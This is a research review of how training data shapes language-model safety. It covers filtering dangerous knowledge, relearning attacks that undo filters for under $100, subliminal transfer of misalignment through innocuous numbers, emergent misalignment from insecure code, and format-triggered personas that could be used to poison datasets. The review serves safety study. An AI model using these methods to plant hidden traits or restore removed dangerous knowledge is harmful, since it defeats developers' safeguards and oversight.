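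The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model trained with placeholders, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the compute, which they call a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

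The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably an extrapolation. If computation grew with the square of model size, as it usually does, the smallest model in the series used roughly a thousandth as much as the largest, so none was as weak as the comparison requires. Loss also falls slowly as computation grows, so a huge slowdown can correspond to a moderate difference in how well a model predicts text. But exam results also suggest that filtering weakened medical ability. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, lost a little in biology, and lost nothing noticeable in other subjects.

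A filter's effectiveness depends heavily on how accurate its labels are. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels about 11% of the time, and when they flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal, which cuts far more text. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a large enough model still learned most other subjects from the remaining text, but its general performance suffered somewhat.

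Filtering could make refusal training harder, because a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The placeholder model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. However, token filtering made models worse at telling branches of medicine apart, so a developer would have difficulty training one to answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious disease.

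### Containing what the labels miss

Because labels will miss some dangerous text, another approach, called knowledge localisation, tries to confine what the model learns from that text to one part of the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small group of weights in every layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject can change only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled as safe, the training program switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. All remaining text, including unlabelled dangerous text, can change every weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

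Unlabelled text about the unwanted subject seems to end up in the reserved weights because they have already specialised in that subject, so new text about it mostly changes them. To measure this, the team trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left the labels off 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the team deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as if it had trained on 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled total. With an ordinary filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

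The team then removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. At any given level of general knowledge, localisation removed more knowledge of biology than either a filter that dropped only biology articles or one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Localisation needed 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

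These models are tiny, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from useful biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Ethan Roland and colleagues that used models with up to 5 billion parameters and found stronger effects in the larger ones.

### How quickly can someone put the knowledge back?

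O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is impressive only by comparison with earlier methods, since someone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing at current prices.

That price does not include the training data. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of 24,453 papers, and they think gathering good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. A dangerous collection might be even harder to assemble. Filtering would then protect a model mainly because the attacker lacks the data the developer removed, and it would give little protection against anyone who has that data.

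The protein study covers a case in which the data are easy to get. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, and learn by predicting hidden ones. Developers of such models already use filtering as a safeguard. Evo 2's developers, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2-type models, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, on datasets with different sets of viral proteins removed. They used the virus classifications in public databases, which avoided many of the labelling problems that affect web text.

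Filtering worked, and it worked better in larger models. When the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The effect was uneven across viruses, though. In the largest model, one family accounted for over three-quarters of the performance lost on the main prediction task.

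The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences, most of which are public. Even the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart on the main task after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. The cost was three to six times as high for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 650-million-parameter one, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model of each kind, so the trend is uncertain. Their tests also measure how well a model handles viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how that relates to the harm someone could do with the model.

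In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) try to make relearning harder. They filter medical documents out of a web corpus, then use some of them for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they add one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The largest model had about a billion parameters. After document filtering alone, it needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. With suppression added, it needed 2.09 million, more than 20 times as many. With token filtering, it needed 0.23 million. Suppression hardly affected general performance, but it made the model somewhat worse at biology than document filtering alone did.

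Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The advantage also depends on the test. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack for longer and measured answers to medical questions, the suppressed model stayed worse than the document-filtered model but ended up level with the token-filtered one.

Filtering was undone after 0.10 million tokens here but withstood 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies measure different things. A model can probably learn to predict medical papers better just by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas *Deep Ignorance* required it to answer questions correctly. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, which also measured prediction, the filtered models needed 85 million to 92 million tokens of biology to restore the knowledge, more than half of the roughly 137 million that the filter had removed. The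 model with localised knowledge also needed 92 million, so localisation was no harder to undo than the stricter filter. RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training, was undone after 13 million.

The studies also disagree about larger models. Rathi and Radford found that they needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

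### Search tools and permitted facts

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly when they saw only the question, but did well when the prompt also included the summary. A search tool could supply the same kind of text.

Adding circuit breaking helped, because models with it tended to answer wrongly even when given the summary. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

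O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the paper can also read it, so in such cases the model adds little. This is persuasive when one page contains the answer, but less so when the model has to find twenty papers, reconcile them and explain the result to a beginner, a task the experiment didn't test. A company that keeps its weights private could also make use of the weakness by letting only approved researchers connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers.

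A model may also use permitted data to work out some of what was excluded. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap in viral protein scores between it and the original unfiltered model, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral measurements. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

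Language models might be able to work out the removed material by reasoning. Someone with a good grasp of chemistry can derive facts that aren't in their textbooks, and models can also infer facts from hints scattered across many documents. None of these filtering experiments tested a model that could reason at length about the excluded subject. Rathi and Radford point out that such a model would at least have to write out much of its reasoning, which would give a monitoring system more to detect.

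### What filtering suits, and what it doesn't

The information that helps someone make a vaccine can also help someone misuse a virus, and a better classifier can't separate the two uses when they depend on the same document. Dangerous knowledge can also be spread over many harmless documents, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* argues about toxic molecules. The experiments suggest that filtering can still work if the developer gives up most of a subject. They give less reason to think a filter could remove a few dangerous procedures and leave the surrounding science intact. Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues, propose offering two models, a public one without knowledge of the subject and one with that knowledge for trusted users. Localisation can produce both in a single training run.

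Bengio and colleagues argue in the *International AI Safety Report* that filtering suits broad domains of knowledge better than narrow behaviours. The evidence on toxic text supports this. Two teams filtered toxic and other harmful content out of their training data, then gave the resulting models safety training. These models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data and given the same safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's filtered models further and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

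O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering out virology is a different problem from filtering for good conduct. Precise scientific facts come from a small part of the corpus, so a model that isn't trained on that part can't produce them. But insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special knowledge, and a model can learn how to do either from almost any text.

The largest open question is whether these results hold for larger models. The biggest model in these studies had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. The trend so far is encouraging, since filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful supplied by a search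 tool. In the worked example above, the filter missed nearly 300,000 such documents.

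## Can data that look harmless teach harmful behaviour?

A filter checks one document or one token at a time, and a human reviewer works in much the same way. This is enough only if everything harmful that a model could learn from a dataset is visible in at least one item. In several experiments, models learned harmful behaviour that wasn't visible in any single item.

### Facts pieced together from hints

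A developer might delete every document that states a dangerous fact but keep thousands that hint at it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact from such hints, using harmless facts in place of dangerous ones. They gave five big cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction between the code-named city and a known one. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement revealed much.

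When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer in questions about local food, giving the right dish a 57% probability when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The models wrote out no reasoning and the prompts included none of the statements, so the models had probably identified the cities during training.

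Another of the team's tasks is an even harder case for a reviewer. Each training example shows only whether the sum of a few hidden digits, all 0 or 1, is odd or even. Suppose there are four digits, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, and one example shows that *A* + *B* + *C* is odd. This gives no information about *A*, which is 1 in half of the combinations that fit, so someone reading the examples one by one would not find any of the digits. But examples for all four groups of three digits are together enough to work out every digit. Adding the four sums counts each digit three times, so the total is odd exactly when *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* is odd, and comparing that with *A* + *B* + *C* gives *D*. On this kind of task, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave the correct digits an average probability of 80%.

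The ability was unreliable. Models did poorly, though better than chance, when they had to identify two unnamed arithmetic rules mixed together. Treutlein and colleagues also built their datasets specifically to test the ability, and they thought models of the time were unlikely to infer anything as complex as real dangerous knowledge. That may not hold for current models, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare the two.

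The hints can be spread across different datasets. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on statements about a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, including that it speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training data to make inferences about later examples. A company that checks each phase of training separately could therefore approve two datasets that are each harmless and miss what a model could infer by combining them.

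### Numbers that carry a preference

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from text that has no visible connection with the trait, unlike the statements about City 50337, which were about the city. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The teacher is an ordinary chat model with an added instruction to love, for example, cats. The researchers ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any answer containing more than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never receives the instruction about cats. The researchers then ask the student questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" In one version, in which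 the teacher was told to love wolves, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning and in up to 50.4% afterwards.

Cloud's team found that a teacher model could also pass on misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive conduct, and that traits could pass through code and written reasoning as well as numbers. A developer could therefore remove every harmful sentence from a teacher's output and still pass on the teacher's misalignment.

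Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for the part of the data that carries the preference. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had started an answer with each number. Students trained on these lists still acquired 40–92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. At least in Pythia, much of the signal was in these frequencies. A reviewer would have to count numbers across 10,000 lists to notice that 482, say, is slightly too common, because no single list shows it.

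### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that explains why imitation can pass on a trait when teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. The loss *L* is lower the more strongly a model shows the trait. The teacher acquires the trait through a small training step that changes its weights by Δ = −ε∇*L*, where ε is the size of the step and ∇*L* is the direction in which *L* rises fastest.

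The student then learns to copy the teacher's output on some unrelated input. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the output on this input responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, and one training step to reduce the difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the student's step size. The resulting change in the student's *L* is approximately

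∇*L* · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = −(η/ε) ‖*J*Δ‖² ≤ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so copying the teacher never weakens the trait, and it strengthens the trait whenever training changed the teacher's output on that input. This is true whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* differs from the teacher's, so the expression is no longer a square and copying could strengthen or weaken the trait.

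The proof covers a single tiny step, while real training takes thousands. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the analysis to many steps and find that a term with the same guarantee remains, along with others that lack it. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that have no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55.3% of real digits, although it had never trained on one. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that pointed towards better digit recognition, the student matched the spare outputs just as well but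 recognised only 10.1% of digits, about what guessing would give.

In language models, shared starting weights make a large difference to the transfer of preferences but aren't necessary for it. Tang and colleagues used number lists to pass animal preferences between Pythia models that had the same design and pretraining corpus but differed in starting weights, data order, or both. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student, and the typical gain when it did.

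| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every comparison student | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A few pairs that shared neither still showed large gains, up to 61 points. Transferring skills may require a closer match between teacher and student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a copy of itself that was good at the task. A Nemotron model showed no real improvement, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control. So when a developer trains a student on synthetic data, it matters whether the student was built from the same weights as the teacher.

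### Does subliminal learning need unusual training?

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. When the team varied the size of the add-on, the effect rose and then fell, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction used in training.

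Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns nearly the same shift because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. When the team cancelled the shift while the teacher wrote the numbers, the preference hardly transferred. This also explains why some preferences don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the shift directly to the model had no effect on its preferences, and students didn't learn those four preferences either. Like Nief and colleagues, the team found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training.

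Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect when they fine-tuned all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. So the effect doesn't require LoRA, though their models were far smaller than the others and had no chat training. Nobody has settled how strong the effect is when a leading developer trains a large model in the usual way.

On-policy distillation, a common training method, seems to strengthen the transfer of misalignment. The student writes its own text and the teacher only scores each token, so a reviewer who inspected the training text would be reading the student's own writing. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment still passed from teacher to student, and more strongly than when the student trained on the teacher's answers. The experiments used LoRA on models with 7 to 14 billion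 parameters. Training on good examples of almost any one kind, or with a well-behaved teacher, was enough to restore good conduct.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A model can also generalise much further from its examples than its developer expects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples that answered coding requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it occurred in about 20% of answers to eight questions the team had picked for their interesting results, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

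*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that the team used. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the resulting models behaved normally. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users openly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Those models seemed to behave normally too. A reviewer who read only the answers would have had to judge both insecure datasets the same, yet only one of them made the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference was intent, because openly requested code can be explained without assuming that the assistant is malicious.

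Training on the openly requested code, the second control, now appears to cause some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this code and then worded their test questions to resemble the training requests, as if for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. With GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study, by Dickson, in which the openly requested code also raised misalignment above the original model's level.

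Diluting the bad data can hide the problem. After training on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt told it to format its answer as a piece of Python text. Further training on 10,000 helpful examples worked better, reducing the rate in a model trained only on insecure code to 0.41%, even with the Python prompt.

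Anyone who can read insecure code can see that it is harmful, and a security scanner would catch much of it. A harder test uses examples that no reviewer would have reason to reject.

### Harmless answers that add up

Betley and colleagues built such a dataset in a later study. It contains 90 questions and answers about personal matters, and each answer fits the life of Adolf Hitler. One gives Wagner as a favourite composer, which is true of many people, but the 90 answers together identify Hitler. All 90 questions also ask for the same unusual answer format, and the team mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data behaved normally until a prompt asked for that format. When a prompt did ask for it, the models in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. Someone could use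 the same method to poison a dataset.

Terry (2026) reports in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* that the same study by Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it were in the 19th century. Both results make sense in hindsight, because the training examples in each case share something that explains the new behaviour.

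In his own experiment, Terry fine-tuned one model on 99 answers naming favourite sports teams from the American South and another on 98 naming teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed, sometimes a lot, but in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side. For example, both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0 out of 9, whereas the original model gave 5. Nobody could have predicted these changes by reading the training answers. Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to state opinions, or become less coherent.

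Perhaps any sufficiently odd training data can make a model misaligned. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that a small Llama model became misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and also after training on 200 practical answers that mentioned things like manure. Neither dataset contains anything malicious, which makes it harder to believe that the model always infers a bad intention from its examples. It also makes datasets harder to review, because reviewers would have to look for strange content as well as harmful content.

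Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to cause emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it. For 12 of these datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost none of the effect. The researchers warn, though, that reported rates depend on the questions, the model used as judge and the score that counts as misaligned. The usual tests can also count a general loss of ability as misalignment.

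### How common is emergent misalignment, and what explains it?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o but found it much less common in other models. Of 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Leading models are also large, so they may be susceptible too. Openly harmful data affected more of the models, and reckless medical advice made all 12 misaligned.

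Misalignment from training on insecure code usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have stopped before any misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill the model was learning. For GPT-4o, which doesn't allow early stopping, a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. Developers can use either method only after noticing that there is something to prevent, which is hard when the data look harmless.

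Removing most of the bad examples may not prevent misalignment. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training only on a random 5% of a bad-advice dataset produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it, though training on 1% did not.

The spread of the effect is partly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They reject the popular explanation that the model adopts an evil character, because instructing a model to play one did not produce this pattern. The same material caused roughly half as much misalignment when presented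 as code instead of advice. Askin and colleagues similarly found that misalignment spread more readily to the same kind of task on a new subject than to a different task on the same subject. Training on bad medical advice is therefore more likely to lead to bad financial advice than to bad summaries of medical papers.

### Two rules that fit the same data

These surprises are possible because training data rarely determine a single behaviour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on test data that resemble the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Even the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples, can affect which of these models a developer gets.

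Three of the open models tested by Schreiber and Goldstein became misaligned with one seed but not with the other, on identical data. Dubiński and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tried to protect models against the Hitler dataset. They added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example, to account for the odd answers. They trained ten models that differed only in their seeds, and in nine of them the Hitler persona almost disappeared from ordinary tests. But when the prompt included "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the nine never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A complete and accurate list of the training data would not distinguish between these models, because they were all trained on the same data.

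The video game CoinRun shows how harmless-looking data can teach a model the wrong goal. A character starts at the left end of each level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "go to the far right" both fit the training data perfectly.

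| | Coin at the right end (every training level) | Coin in the middle (new level) |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to the coin" | reward of 10 | reward of 10 |
| "Go to the right end" | reward of 10 | usually misses the coin |

When the researchers moved the coin, the agents typically ran past it to the end of the level. They had kept their skill at avoiding enemies and obstacles but used it for the wrong purpose, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Each training level would have looked fine on inspection, because the fault was that the coin was at the end of every one. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin appeared at random within the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere.

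The equivalent for a chatbot might be a set of conversations in which the honest answer is always also the one the user likes. Each conversation would be a good example of honesty, but the set would teach flattery just as well as honesty. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that good performance on familiar data can't guarantee good performance on unfamiliar data, and that developers need to supply further information about the task. Adding conversations in which the honest answer is unwelcome would supply that information.

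### What item-by-item review can establish

Checking each item can support a claim about the items, such as that no document in a corpus gives instructions for making a nerve agent. It also removes the data that most reliably have bad effects, such as reckless medical advice. It can't establish what the items imply together, whether some harmless word or number appears too often, or which situations are missing. If another model wrote the text, checking it can't show what that model was like.

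Even a review that catches every harmful action may not stop a dataset from teaching harmful behaviour. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) used records of AI agents carrying out tasks with harmful intent. Models trained on the full records leaked information in 24.9% of tests. When the researchers removed every harmful action from the records before training, the rate was 24.6%. With records that were harmless from the start, it was 15.5%. Neither of the last two datasets contained harmful actions, and the difference in their effects came from how the records had been produced.

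Some researchers judge examples by their effect on a model instead of by their content. In *Concept Influence* (2026), removing the examples that most influenced a harmful trait greatly reduced it, but some of the simpler methods failed to find harmful examples in unfamiliar kinds of data, such as mathematics problems. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that reads a dataset, predicts which faults it will cause and removes the examples responsible. On a set of real chat data, it did slightly better than no filtering, though the difference was within the margin of error.

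Reading the data is still useful for deciding how to test the finished model. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on diluted insecure code passed ordinary tests but failed when the prompt looked like their training data. A tester who knows that a dataset contains code templates, or 90 questions in an odd format, can write prompts that resemble them instead of having to find the trigger by luck.

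## Can data be chosen so that a model behaves well?

Developers can also choose data that they hope will teach a model to behave well. Filtering out dangerous knowledge works by keeping a model ignorant, which won't make it honest or polite. A developer who finds harmful text in a corpus can remove it, label it as harmful, rewrite it, or leave it in and add better examples. Researchers have tried all four, mostly on small models.

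### Removing toxic text

Shayne Longpre and colleagues measured the downsides of removing data in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) by training 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently selected data. Filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce it, but they also did worse on standard benchmarks and became worse, sometimes only slightly, at recognising toxicity. One filter removed 9.2% of the Pile, a popular corpus, which lowered the model's scores for toxic output by about 18% on average and its scores for recognising toxic text by 1%.

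Few people now use a model straight after pretraining, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked how toxic a model is after its developer has tried to correct it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4, which they treat as clean. They then varied how much text they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum, from 0% to 25% of the total. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

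| Correction | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering of the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan posts made the uncorrected model more toxic, but after every kind of correction it was less toxic than the clean one.

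The explanation Li and colleagues propose concerns how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, written as a vector of length 1, the concept's entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

Eᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, for *j* ≠ *i*.

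Steering pushes the model's activity away from the toxic direction. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with ordinary medical talk about the body. A push of size 1 then also moves the medical concept by 0.8, which makes the model worse at discussing ordinary medical topics. With an overlap of 0.2, the developer could push four times as hard with the same side effect. The team trained toy models that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, and found that a rare pattern became less entangled as they added more examples of it.

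The evidence from Olmo itself is weaker. The team trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the model's internal activity, and these were about one percentage point more accurate when 25% of the training data came from 4chan. The team didn't measure entanglement in Olmo.

The benefit for steering peaked at 10% and then shrank, and the best amount could be quite different for a larger model. The benefit also depends on keeping the steering in place. When the team attacked the models with automatically generated prompts, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model with strong steering and 46% of the time against the clean model with strong steering. Without steering, the rates were 82% and 80%. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can switch the steering off and get the more toxic model.

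### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, kept much of the harmful material but changed its form. Classifiers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and turned these dialogues into short lessons in ethics.

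The team also labelled unsafe text by inserting a warning marker at random positions. While the model writes an answer, a search program checks how likely the marker is to come next after each possible continuation, and discards the half of the continuations where it is most likely.

The models had 1.7 billion parameters. Before any safety training, harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time against the ordinary model and 11% against the safety-pretrained one. Standard safety training then brought the success rate close to zero for every model, so a test at that point would have found no difference. The difference returned when the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety.

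| Pretraining data | Successful attacks after the mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8 |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1 |
| The same, with ethics lessons added | 20.0 |
| The same, with warning markers | about 8 |

Removing harmful text, with no other change, made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The final drop in successful attacks probably came from both the search program and the labelled data. But the timing of the labels clearly mattered, because about 30% of attacks succeeded when the team introduced the labels only in fine-tuning.

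The safety-pretrained models matched ordinary ones on standard benchmarks. The paper is inconsistent about whether they refuse too many harmless requests. Its introduction describes a modest effect, but its results section reports none.

The best time to start removing and rephrasing harmful text during pretraining is less clear. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, started after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. The two later starts often gave the most robust models with ordinary text generation, but starting at the beginning worked better with a search that steers towards safe answers.

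### How a corpus portrays AI

Novels, news stories and safety research often describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from them how AI assistants behave might then behave that way itself, an idea known as self-fulfilling misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One corpus was ordinary web text, and another left out most discussion of AI. The other two combined ordinary text with synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly in one corpus and well in the other.

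The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. The table gives the share of bad choices on the 2,671 questions for which the team wrote synthetic documents. All four models had the same post-training. For the last column, the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

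| Pretraining corpus | Bad choices before post-training (%) | Bad choices after post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 34 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 28 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 21 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 9 |

Good examples helped far more than removal did. They also helped on the 1,503 questions that had no matching documents, where the rate before post-training fell from 40% to 6%. Before post-training, the gap between the model trained on good examples and the ordinary one was about 36 points, and between 61% and 81% of that gap remained afterwards, depending on the prompt. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four points.

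The model trained on examples of badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. This resembles the 4chan result, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that early exposure makes bad conduct easier for post-training to target. But bad examples added only in the final billion tokens of pretraining did lasting damage. That model chose badly 74% of the time before post-training and 43% of the time after it.

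Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) also found that the end of pretraining has a large influence. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, they trained six copies of a model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning on instructions, the copies scored within about a point of each other on refusals and general ability. Further identical training then produced very different results, and safety text protected a model only if it was in those last 500 million tokens.

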